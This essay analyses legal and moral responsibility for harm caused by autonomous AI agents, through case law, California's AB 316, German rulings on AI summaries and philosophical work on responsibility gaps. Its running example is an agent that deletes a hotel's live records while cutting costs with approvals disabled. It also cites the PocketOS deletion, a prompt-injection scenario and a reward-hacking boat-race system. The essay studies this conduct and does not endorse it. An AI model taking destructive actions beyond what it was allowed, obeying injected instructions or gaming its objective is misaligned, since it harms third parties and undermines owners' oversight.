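The conclusion follows only if "freely chose" means the same thing in both premises. When lawyers excuse someone because another person freely chose to act, they mean that the other person understood the situation and was under no pressure. Software companies call a system an agent merely because it takes actions. An AI agent can therefore pick deletion from several options without choosing freely in the sense that excuses other people.

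The best-known attempt at this defence is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before the flight. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him $812.02. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". News reports attribute that phrase to the airline, but the passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) shows that it was the tribunal's. The tribunal also said that the airline had not explained its position, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a well-argued version of the defence.

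### When another person's choice excuses

The first premise comes from a principle in Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. In their example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames into a forest, he caused the forest fire. If a second man sees the flames dying and pours petrol on them, the second man caused the forest fire, although the cigarette is still a but-for cause. The second man's act breaks the causal link because it was free, deliberate and informed, and he meant the forest to burn.

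The earlier person usually remains liable when the later act lacks one of these features. The stallholders in *Scott v. Shepherd* threw the firework on deliberately, but only to protect themselves. People who act under threat or by mistake, or who are too young to understand what they are doing, also do not break the causal link.

A person's free choice to cause harm does not always excuse the people whose earlier conduct made the harm possible. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for two hours and left the front door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to lock it. A thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The court made the decorator pay for the loss because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

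In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp at night, allegedly while the officers supervising them were asleep, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for the officers' carelessness because the offenders were likely to take a boat if they tried to escape. American law reaches similar results through section 34 of the Restatement, which applies its risk test when another person's act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

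The owner is in much the same position as the decorator. Approvals exist to stop an agent from carrying out a bad choice, so an owner who switches them off cannot use that choice as an excuse. The tests the developer skipped had the same purpose, so the defence fails for both of them, even if the AI agent was as free as the thief. Its freedom would matter more for a defendant who had no duty to guard against such a choice, or who could not have expected it.

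### Tool, animal, child or employee

The deletion was probably not a free choice by Hart and Honoré's standard. The agent was trying to lower the bill, as the owner had asked, not to harm the hotel. It may also have mistaken the hotel's volume for unused data. The case is harder if the agent's log shows that it identified the records as live and deleted them anyway. The law has no settled category for such a system, so lawyers compare it with things they already know.

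The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared AI with a tool, saying that AI systems "are not responsible actors" and that the only question is which people or companies should answer for them. The comparison fits a script that deletes four volumes named by the owner. It fits less well when the owner gives an agent only an objective and the agent chooses to delete a volume, because the user of a tool decides what it does. Taken literally, the comparison assigns too much responsibility to the owner, as if they had typed the command, and too little to the developer, whose training shaped what the agent would do. Mishcon de Reya quote a statement in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft that English private law had never had to deal with autonomy "other than in humans", so precedents about tools do not settle the matter.

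An animal at least acts on its own. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter asking California's governor to approve a law against the autonomy defence, argued that the negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot shift the blame to the dog. But the law on animals relies on long experience of how each species tends to behave, and nobody has that experience of a model released last month. A thousand firms may also run the same model, so a deletion at one of them is a warning to the others and to the developer, whereas one dog's bite reveals little about other dogs. The comparison is also stricter than the law the letter supported. A dog's owner in California usually has to pay for a bite even if the owner was careful, but the hotel would still have to prove carelessness or some other ground of liability.

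The Taskforce compared the AI system to a child. According to Mandagere, it noted in its statement that a child's limited autonomy does not usually break the causal link, even when the child acts deliberately and voluntarily. This is the best of the comparisons on causation, because a child can plan, ignore instructions and act on purpose, and the adult who left a loaded gun within reach is still liable.

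The comparison with children has a weakness, because courts discount children's choices on the basis that they understand less than adults. An AI agent may have far more information than the owner about what a storage command does, even if it has none about which hotel depends on the data. A 17-year-old's deliberate act is also more likely to break the causal link than a 7-year-old's, so if limited understanding were the only reason to hold deployers liable, they would become harder to sue as their agents became more capable. A better reason is that the agent was carrying out the owner's purposes, while a child acts for their own. A child is also a legal person whom the victim can sue, so excusing the adult does not necessarily leave the victim without a claim.

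Much like an employee, an AI agent works towards an objective that someone else has set and has some freedom over the means. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He points out that a company is liable for the errors of writers it hires, and that it would have a reason to replace them with AI if doing so let it escape liability.

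English law does not go that far. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong only because the employee is a person who can commit one, as Mishcon de Reya explain, so this kind of liability does not extend to an AI system. If a clerk at the booking firm carelessly deleted the records, the firm would normally be liable even if it had trained and supervised the clerk well. If an AI agent does the same thing, the hotel has to find a human who was careless, or rely on its contract. The main exception is a duty that the law does not let anyone delegate. Mandagere gives the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool and cannot avoid liability to a patient by blaming a defect in the tool.

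Comparing an AI system to an employee might help a defendant, because employers are not usually liable for what employees do outside their duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wondered whether the owners of "rogue" AI would make a similar argument. The argument would fail in the case of the hotel's records, because deleting data was a way of cutting the bill. It would be stronger in the PocketOS case, where nobody had given the agent the key or asked for the fix.

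### Autonomous acts and misuse in the Taskforce's statement

The Taskforce treats an AI system's own acts differently from misuse by a criminal. In its view, it is "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. In a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, the statement adds that much will depend on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

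Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes how the Taskforce compares AI developers and deployers to a knife manufacturer when a bad actor misuses their system. The manufacturer presumably knows that some people will use its knives to hurt others, but it is generally not liable because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the causal link. Similarly, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent misuse that they could and should have prevented. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable.

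The contrast is better explained by whose purpose the act served. A criminal uses the knife for a purpose of their own, while the AI agent was pursuing the objective its deployer had set. Freshfields instead writes that autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions, but that it is not always clear who could be legally responsible for them. Closeness to a human decision would normally help the defendant, since human decisions break the causal link. The lack of anyone else to sue is a reason to want the deployer to pay, but it does not make the deployer a cause, and the Taskforce accepts that the victim sometimes bears the loss where nobody is at fault.

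Some cases involve both an autonomous act and misuse. Suppose the agent, while looking for savings, reads a file in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to delete the hotel's records, an attack known as prompt injection. The stranger has misused the agent, but the agent has also acted without anyone's approval. How the case is classified should matter less than whether an ordinary precaution would have stopped the deletion. An owner who had switched off approvals could and should have prevented the misuse, so the Taskforce's exception would probably cover the owner. A developer that had taken reasonable steps to make the agent ignore such instructions would have a much better defence.

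The hotel's position is also weaker than "highly likely" suggests. The Taskforce does not propose strict liability for autonomous acts in general, so the hotel would still have to prove negligence. The phrase is best read to mean that the agent's autonomy will not usually break the causal link. The exception for unforeseeable acts may also be wide. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes that AI can find unexpected ways to reach an objective, which raises the question of whether a reasonable programmer could have predicted the failure.

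The exception is most useful to companies that supply general-purpose models for others to build on, which in the PocketOS case would be Anthropic. Freshfields reports that the Taskforce thinks such companies are usually less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

### California's Assembly Bill 316

California bars the autonomy defence by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It has three subdivisions:

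- Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with any level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition covers far more than AI agents. The Assembly committee thought it would apply to search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models.
- Subdivision (b) applies when a claimant sues someone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".
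- Subdivision (c) leaves the defendant free to present any other affirmative defence (one that the defendant has to raise and prove), "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". The defendant may also present other evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity, meaning their share of responsibility for the harm.

If the hotel sued in California, subdivision (b) would cover the owner, who used the agent, and the developer, who built it. It would probably not cover the cloud provider, which did neither. The provider could still argue that the agent's choice caused the harm, although the ordinary rules on intervening acts might defeat that argument.

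| What a defendant might argue | Effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete the records, so I did not cause the loss | Barred |
| A tested agent would have deleted them too | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| Nobody could have expected an agent to delete live data | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The owner switched off approvals | Allowed, as evidence of another person's fault |
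| The jury should assign 40% of the fault to the agent | Probably barred, since an AI system is not a legal person or entity |

The bill's two sponsors were the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego's law school and the Organization for Social Media Safety. They argued that companies that profit from a machine's autonomy should not be able to use it to escape liability. The Institute added that an AI system has no bank account or insurance, so a successful defence would leave victims with nothing and give companies less reason to take care. It also wanted to avoid years of lawsuits over the point. Its letter cited Glimpse AI, a chatbot company that had declined to limit conversations about suicide because doing so would be "censorship" of its AI's "language and thoughts". The company gave this reason in reply to a complaint, not as a legal defence, but it resembles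 the argument the sponsors feared.

The trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress called it premature because California was still debating how to divide liability among model developers, application developers and users. TechNet warned that the bill would exclude arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, which could create strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. It said the bill only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail anyway.

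This reply answers TechNet, but it also weakens the sponsors' case for urgency, because banning a defence that already fails would change few verdicts. The main benefit would be fewer motions and appeals, and that depends on how clearly lawyers can tell the barred argument from the permitted ones.

The Legislature added subdivision (c) after the committees had considered the bill. By June 2025 TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had narrowed their objection, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). They accepted the bill's aim but feared that a court might exclude any evidence about an AI system that was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the comparative fault of others. The committee replied that defendants could still present relevant evidence. Subdivision (c) names the same three subjects, and the sponsor wrote in a September 2025 letter that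 Senate amendments had removed the opposition.

### Whether foreseeability readmits the defence

A developer who cannot argue that the agent acted autonomously might instead argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Both arguments would use much the same evidence, such as logs showing that the agent came up with the deletion by itself. An earlier legislative analysis, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, predicted that defendants would claim an AI system had acted unforeseeably and called this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The final text does not foreclose it, because subdivision (c) expressly allows evidence on foreseeability.

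If autonomy were a defence, it would protect a developer that had seen its agent delete live data in 10 of 100 test runs and released it anyway. Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable would not protect that developer, because the hotel could cite the developer's own test results. The hotel could also cite incidents such as the PocketOS deletion, so the unforeseeability argument should weaken as similar accidents accumulate. Developers have long known that AI systems find unexpected routes to an objective. The Assembly committee's example is an early system that learned to score more points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and hitting other boats than by finishing the race.

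The hardest argument to classify is that the agent's choice was an unforeseeable superseding cause. A developer who makes it is claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which subdivision (b) bars, but is also contesting causation and foreseeability, which subdivision (c) protects. On the most sensible reading, a court should treat the agent's act as it would the failure of any other machine. The developer could then show that harm of this kind was unforeseeable, but could not treat the agent as an independent person whose decision breaks the causal link.

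Even on that reading, the barred defence could return if courts described the harm so narrowly that a developer would be liable only if it could have foreseen the exact command. How far subdivision (b) changes the law will therefore depend largely on how narrowly judges describe the harm in the first lawsuits that rely on it.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German court has gone further and treated the system's independent contribution as a reason to hold the company behind it liable. Two Munich publishers complained about AI Overviews, Google's summaries above its search results. When someone searched for the publishing house's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's own search box suggested, the overview answered yes and described the business as known for dubious practices. It associated the publishers with unrelated companies accused of trapping customers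 in subscriptions. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

A Munich regional court ruled for the publishers on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information, that users could check the links, and that it was liable only after someone told it about an obvious violation. German courts had limited ordinary search engines' liability in this way because nobody could use the internet without them and a search company can't investigate every page it lists.

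The court refused to extend the protection to AI Overviews. They summarise the results in new words and a new structure, and the ones in this case contained claims that appeared in no source. People can use the internet without them, and Google can compare a summary with the pages it draws on. Google also had to accept the output as its own because it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the algorithms. Finally, the court noted that protecting Google would leave a gap, because the publishers could not sue the operators of the linked websites over false claims that those websites had never made.

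This reasoning makes the AI's autonomy count against Google, because the more the AI added to its sources, the less Google could claim to be only passing on their content. Although the overview counted as Google's statement, the court gave it less weight as free speech because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction, as PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* recounts.

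The ruling would help the hotel less than it helped the publishers. The court granted an interim injunction ordering Google to stop making most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages, and German law allows this kind of injunction without proof of fault. The publishers had also warned Google on 2 February, and a similar text appeared eight days later, so the court did not have to decide whether Google would have been liable without a warning. It was also easier to identify who controlled the system, because Google both built it and offered it to the public. In the hotel's case, the owner put the agent to work, but only the developer could change how it behaved.

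The decision is not final, and Google said it would appeal, according to Connor (2026) in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the ruling as part of a convergence with decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That overstates the agreement, since the Frankfurt court accepted liability in principle but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false.

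A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the Berlin judges saw the search company as providing only a technical framework, since users understand that the summaries draw on other websites. That reasoning is weakest where the AI has invented a claim, as in Munich, because the claim came from no other website. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle how far a company is responsible for what its AI system writes.

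## Moral responsibility and the argument that nobody has it

A court that rejects the autonomy defence decides who may have to pay, but it need not decide whether anyone deserves blame. The Munich court ordered Google to stop publishing false claims without finding that anyone at Google was at fault. Some philosophers think that AI will often do serious harm for which no human can fairly be blamed, and they call this a responsibility gap.

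### Blame, answers and repair

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for an outcome. The person must have had control, meaning they could have acted differently and doing so would have affected the outcome. They must also have known, or been in a position to know, what their conduct might lead to. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug that someone else mislabelled lacks knowledge. The owner of the booking firm clearly controlled the decision to switch off approvals and should have known why they existed. The dispute is over whether the owner also controlled and foresaw the deletion.

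A person can be answerable for a harm, meaning that they owe the people affected an explanation, without being to blame for it. In an example from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a mountain rescue commander orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. If the risk was worth taking, the commander has done nothing wrong, but the ranger's family can still demand to know why the commander gave the order.

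Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a duty to repair as a moral duty to compensate the victim, and doubts that someone must be blameworthy to have one. A guest who trips on a loose floorboard and breaks a vase is not to blame, but most people would expect the guest to offer to replace it.

The original argument for a responsibility gap concerned blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adds three more. People may be unable to explain their own AI-assisted decisions to each other, public bodies may be unable to explain theirs to citizens, and the people who build or use a system may not feel obliged to prevent harm.

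### The argument from Matthias and Sparrow

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes how the machine behaves, and whoever uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down their house with a candle, it is their own fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's.

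A machine that learns while it works fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift is not broken, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Nobody programmed it to ignore the 34th floor, and its manufacturer could not have predicted that it would.

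*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied similar reasoning to war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own. The programmers built it to make choices they could not predict, and may have warned the army that they had. The commanding officer sent it out but did not control which targets it chose. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer, which Sparrow did not expect of any machine in the foreseeable future.

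The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are to blame only for what they could control and foresee.
2. Nobody can control or foresee what a learning system will do.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame.
4. Nobody is therefore to blame for the harm it does.

Matthias and Sparrow drew different lessons from this conclusion. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morality and laws. Sparrow thought armies must not use autonomous weapons, because a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

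Few critics dispute the third premise. Tigard (2020) comes closest in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, which treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of technology. People can correct an AI agent, restrict it or stop using it, but none of these would get the hotel an apology or its money. Tigard's approach therefore does not remove the need to ask about the people involved.

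The second premise needs adjusting to fit the hotel's case. Matthias was writing about machines that change their own behaviour while in use, whereas the owner's agent may have learned nothing that Friday. It was unpredictable because of randomness in the model's output and a lack of testing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that systems that do not learn can also create responsibility gaps, so the argument still holds with this adjustment.

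### Control over a risk

Himmelreich replies that a commander can control a risk without controlling the result. On his demanding definition, someone controls an outcome only if it would reliably happen if they gave a certain order and would not happen otherwise. The owner therefore does not control whether the agent deletes the hotel's records, because the agent leaves them alone in 90 out of 100 runs with the same instruction. But the owner does control whether the hotel faces that risk.

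He illustrates this with a killer who has two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

The example is more clear-cut than most cases of delegation, because the killer knows that someone will die. The owner knows only that the agent might delete something, and controls that risk in the same sense that anyone who drives to work controls the risk of a crash. Himmelreich accepts that control is only part of what makes a person responsible. Whether the owner is to blame must also depend on how large the risk was and whether there was a good enough reason to take it.

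Matthias had rejected this kind of answer in a footnote. He wrote that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to decide who is responsible. He sets the standard of knowledge too high. A man who fires a gun over a crowded street does not know whether he will hit anyone, but we blame him because he knew that he might. Courts likewise ask whether harm of that kind was foreseeable.

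Sparrow partly concedes the point. If a weapon is autonomous only in being unpredictable, he writes, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He thinks the officer is excused only when the weapon really chooses its own targets. For Sparrow, a fully autonomous agent acts for ends that it has in some sense chosen for itself. The agent that deleted the hotel's records chose its means, but the owner chose the end, so the owner is closer to the artillery officer.

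Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them. When they kill civilians, he says, nobody is responsible for the deaths. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also makes a comparison with children, but its version leaves the adult liable and is more convincing. A commander who sends armed children into a village is to blame for the killings that follow, partly because he knew he could not control the children.

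### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

In an example from Königs, an engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle, makes no effort to anticipate or reduce its risks, and sends it out, and it injures bystanders. She could not predict or stop the mistake, but she is plainly to blame because she should have done more beforehand. Königs concludes that responsibility gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Anyone who believes in these gaps must either hold that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, which is very hard to accept, or explain what sort of careful conduct it excuses.

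The engineer is to blame because of something she did before she lost control. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame "tracing". A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it hits a cyclist, but had control ten minutes earlier, when they felt drowsy and decided to keep driving. The driver is to blame for the collision because it resulted from that decision.

Tracing involves four steps:

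1. Find an earlier decision that the person controlled.
2. Establish what the person knew, or should have known, when they made it.
3. Judge whether the decision was careless in the light of that knowledge.
4. Check that the harm came from the danger that made the decision careless.

The owner was at home when the agent ran the deletion, but that doesn't excuse the owner any more than being asleep excuses the driver. The owner freely switched off approvals, should have known that agents sometimes choose badly, and was careless because approvals guard against this kind of loss. The same reasoning applies to the developer's decision to skip the tests, if testing would have made a difference.

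This reply leaves the first premise of the gap argument almost intact. Blame still requires control and knowledge, but at the time of the earlier decision rather than when the harm occurred. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) take a similar position in *The risks of autonomous machines* and conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either the harm is nobody's fault or the blame is indirect and falls on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine.

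The second step becomes harder to satisfy as the decision gets more distant. Suppose that, two years before the deletion, an engineer at the developer chose to reward the model for finishing tasks quickly. She controlled that choice, but she could have foreseen little except that some customers' agents would sometimes be hasty. A manager would have known far more if they approved the release after reading that the agent had never been tested for destructive actions.

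Blame can depend on rank as well as time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander with enough knowledge and training can be to blame for knowingly deploying an unpredictable weapon, and so can a car company's manager who puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road. They find it more controversial to blame the engineers who develop such systems, because engineers have less say over whether to release them. An engineer who warned against a release but was overruled has a better excuse than one who never raised the matter.

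### When the earlier decision was careful

Suppose a second owner tests the agent on a copy of the account for a month, gives it a key that cannot delete anything, and requires approval for every risky action on the provider's list. The agent looks for another way to save money and shortens how long the provider keeps the hotel's records. The provider had not listed this as risky because no one had ever used the setting that way. Overnight, the provider's system deletes the records as out of date. The developer and the provider had also taken every reasonable precaution.

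Tracing leads back to several decisions here, all of them sound, so it does not identify anyone to blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would accept this result. On their view, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe it, society tolerates the occasional collapse of a bridge even when everyone took reasonable care. It can tolerate the same from AI systems if it keeps the risk to each person as low as technology allows.

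Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care with AI. Engineers have had centuries to settle that standard for bridges. If the developers of AI agents set their own standard, they may sincerely believe they did everything one could expect of them, while the public would disagree. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that courts used to rely entirely on doctors' opinions of good medical practice and have been moving away from this. The objection affects which cases count as careful, but some will count as careful by any sensible standard.

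Whether those cases leave a gap in responsibility depends on what we compare them with. If a disk failure had destroyed the hotel's records, nobody would insist on finding a culprit. If a clerk had shortened the storage period knowing that it would destroy live records, the clerk would be to blame, however careful the owner had been. Himmelreich uses the second kind of comparison to define a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. Königs replies that the answer depends on which person we imagine, since a clerk who couldn't have known about the records would be blameless too.

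This reply narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it. If the agent's log shows that it had identified the records as live and knew what the new setting would do, a clerk with the same information would be to blame. But if an agent acted instead of a clerk, and all the people involved were careful, nobody is to blame.

Philosophers disagree about how much a responsibility gap matters. Königs points out that the gap excuses only people who were already careful, in response to the fear that people will take less care if they can escape blame. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that nobody can coherently accept that a responsibility gap exists and be indifferent to it. They disagree largely about the word "gap", since Königs had already said that if a gap is by definition a problematic absence of responsibility, his claim would simply be that no gaps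 exist.

Sparrow's weightier concern is that killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats them like vermin. He also believes that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why the victims died. Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments or, better, by using whatever weapon kills the fewest civilians. A monument would be a poor substitute for an explanation, but a careful commander can explain the deaths to the relatives, because a person can be answerable without being at fault.

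Repair does not depend on fault either. If a thousand careful owners each run a one-in-a-thousand risk, they should expect about one loss among them. It would be fair for them all to share the cost, since they all benefit from the agents. Matthias mentions that society already uses insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

### Meaningful human control

Tracing looks for someone to blame after the harm is done. Engineers can also design a system beforehand so that there will be someone who can answer for it, which is part of the idea of meaningful human control. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted more than a person who presses a button. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two design requirements:

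- **Tracking.** The system should be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It should always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human being involved in its design or operation.

The agent failed the tracking condition that Friday. The owner had a reason to cut the bill but a much stronger reason to keep customers' data safe, and the agent acted only on the first. It may also have missed the relevant fact that the volume was in use. An expert could measure how well the agent responds to that fact by running the agent many times with the volume in use and many times with it unused. If the agent deletes the volume in 60 of 100 runs when it is unused and in 10 of 100 when it is in use, the agent responds to the difference, but not reliably enough to be trusted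 with the key.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each step. An owner who clicks "yes" to 200 requests without reading them is involved in every decision but controls very little. An agent that checks whether data are live, and leaves them alone if they are, may be under better control even with approvals turned off.

The tracking condition is vague about conflicts between people's reasons. The hotel neither designed nor deployed the agent, so its interests count only if the owner or the developer has a moral reason to respect them. The owner and the developer do have such a reason, but an agent that followed only what they actually cared about might ignore that reason.

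A different danger with the tracing condition is that a company could satisfy it on paper by naming an employee as the human in charge. If that employee has ten seconds for each request and no power to stop the agent, the company has created a scapegoat, and blaming the employee would violate the first premise of the gap argument. The condition is useful only if the named person has the time, knowledge and authority to prevent harm.

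### A harmless objective and harmful means

"Cut the cloud bill" is an innocent instruction, and whether the owner is to blame for how the agent carried it out depends on what the owner had in mind. A person intends a harm if it is their aim or their chosen means. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead without a good enough reason. A negligent person is unaware of the risk but should have thought of it.

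| What the owner was thinking on Friday | Fault |
|---|---|
| The hotel is about to leave for a rival, and the agent will probably wipe its records, which would serve it right | Intention |
| Agents like this have deleted live data before, and this one might too, but checking would take all evening | Recklessness |
| The bill is too high (the owner never considers what the agent might delete) | Negligence |
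| The agent has passed a month of trials and cannot delete anything | None |

The owner in the original example belongs in the second or third row. Someone who switches off a safeguard has probably wondered, at least briefly, what it is for, which points to recklessness. But many people dismiss warnings without reading them, and an owner who did that was negligent.

Delegating a task to an agent makes it less likely that the owner intends the harm that results. If the owner had decided to delete the hotel's records to save money, they would have intended the deletion, even if they regretted it, because it was their chosen means. When the agent makes that choice, the deletion is part of the agent's plan and not the owner's, so the owner's most serious fault is usually recklessness, although the hotel loses the same records. An owner who says "cut the bill, and I don't want to know how" is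 trying to take advantage of this difference. They suspect that the means may be objectionable, so they are reckless, and their wish not to know makes it worse.

Some philosophers doubt that negligence deserves blame, because a negligent person has no bad thought to be blamed for. John Danaher thinks that negligence is not enough for retributive blame. If he is right, the owner in the third row does not deserve retributive blame. But as Königs observes, the same would be true of an owner who left a gas ring on, so the excuse does not depend on the machine's autonomy.

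It is also unclear how specific the owner's awareness has to be. Someone may know that an agent with a powerful key "could do anything" without thinking of deleted bookings. Knowing that the possibilities include serious harm to other people should be enough for recklessness, since a wider range of dangers is no reason to take less care. Adding "and don't delete anything important" to the instruction would not have been much of a precaution, since PocketOS's safety rules did not stop its agent.

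### Two careless owners

Suppose two owners give the same agent the same instruction on the same Friday, with the same key and approvals off. One agent deletes a hotel's records. The other switches its owner's firm to a cheaper storage plan. The owners were equally careless, but most people would be angrier with the first owner. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made familiar in the 1970s.

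It bears directly on the gap argument because three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. The first owner did not control whether the agent deleted the records.
2. People are responsible only for what they control.
3. The first owner is responsible for the deletion.

Those who accept moral luck reject the second claim and therefore the first premise of the gap argument. Himmelreich rejects the third claim. He thinks people in the owner's position are, strictly speaking, responsible for the risk they took, and that this is usually what we mean when we say they are responsible for the result. On his view, the two owners are equally to blame.

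The two owners seem equally to blame, provided that we separate blame from answerability and repair. The first owner has to answer to the hotel and make good its loss, while the second has no victim. This explains most of the difference in how we would treat them, without implying that the first is a worse person. It does not explain all of it, because many people think the first owner should also feel worse, and would disapprove if that owner shrugged and said the other had done the same.

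Blaming only the unlucky gives the other owners little reason to change. If 100 owners each do this once and the agent deletes live records in 10% of runs, about 90 will hear no complaint. An owner who repeats the instruction every Friday has a 35% chance of getting through ten weeks without a deletion, and may well conclude that the arrangement is safe.

### Many hands and the Minab school strike

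Responsibility can also seem to disappear when too many people share it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It is older than AI and arises in any large organisation where each person contributes a little to a bad result and no one contributes enough to seem responsible for it. AI tends to add more contributors, such as the company that supplies the model and the company that builds a product around it.

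The worst recent case is an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the US-Israeli war that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at the school.

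AI's role in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

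Each of the reported failings would point to different people:

| Reported failing | Who might be to blame | Does it depend on the AI's autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Whoever should have updated or checked the record of the site | No |
| Ignored warnings | Whoever received them and went ahead | No |
| Over-reliance on AI | Whoever approved the target without checking it, and whoever set up a process that left no time to check | Partly |

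The first two are familiar human failings, and someone who ignored a specific warning about a school would have been reckless. Only the third resembles a responsibility gap. Sparrow foresaw it in 2007, when he wrote that a version of his problem remains even if a human makes the final decision, if that person depends on information from an AI system. A pilot who sees something marked as hostile on a screen may have no way to check whether it is.

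Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision therefore does not settle who was to blame. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, so this does not show how long anyone spent on the school. If the people who approved targets lacked the time or information to question them, tracing would lead to the senior officers who set the pace and chose the required checks. They would have controlled those decisions and should have known that fast approvals based on old data would sometimes kill civilians.

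The blame for 120 deaths should not be divided into shares too small to matter, because blame is not a fixed quantity. An officer who ignored a warning would be just as much to blame if an analyst had also failed to update a file. Some of those involved may have made only small, understandable mistakes. That would excuse them, but not the people whose job was to design a process that prevented small mistakes from killing children.

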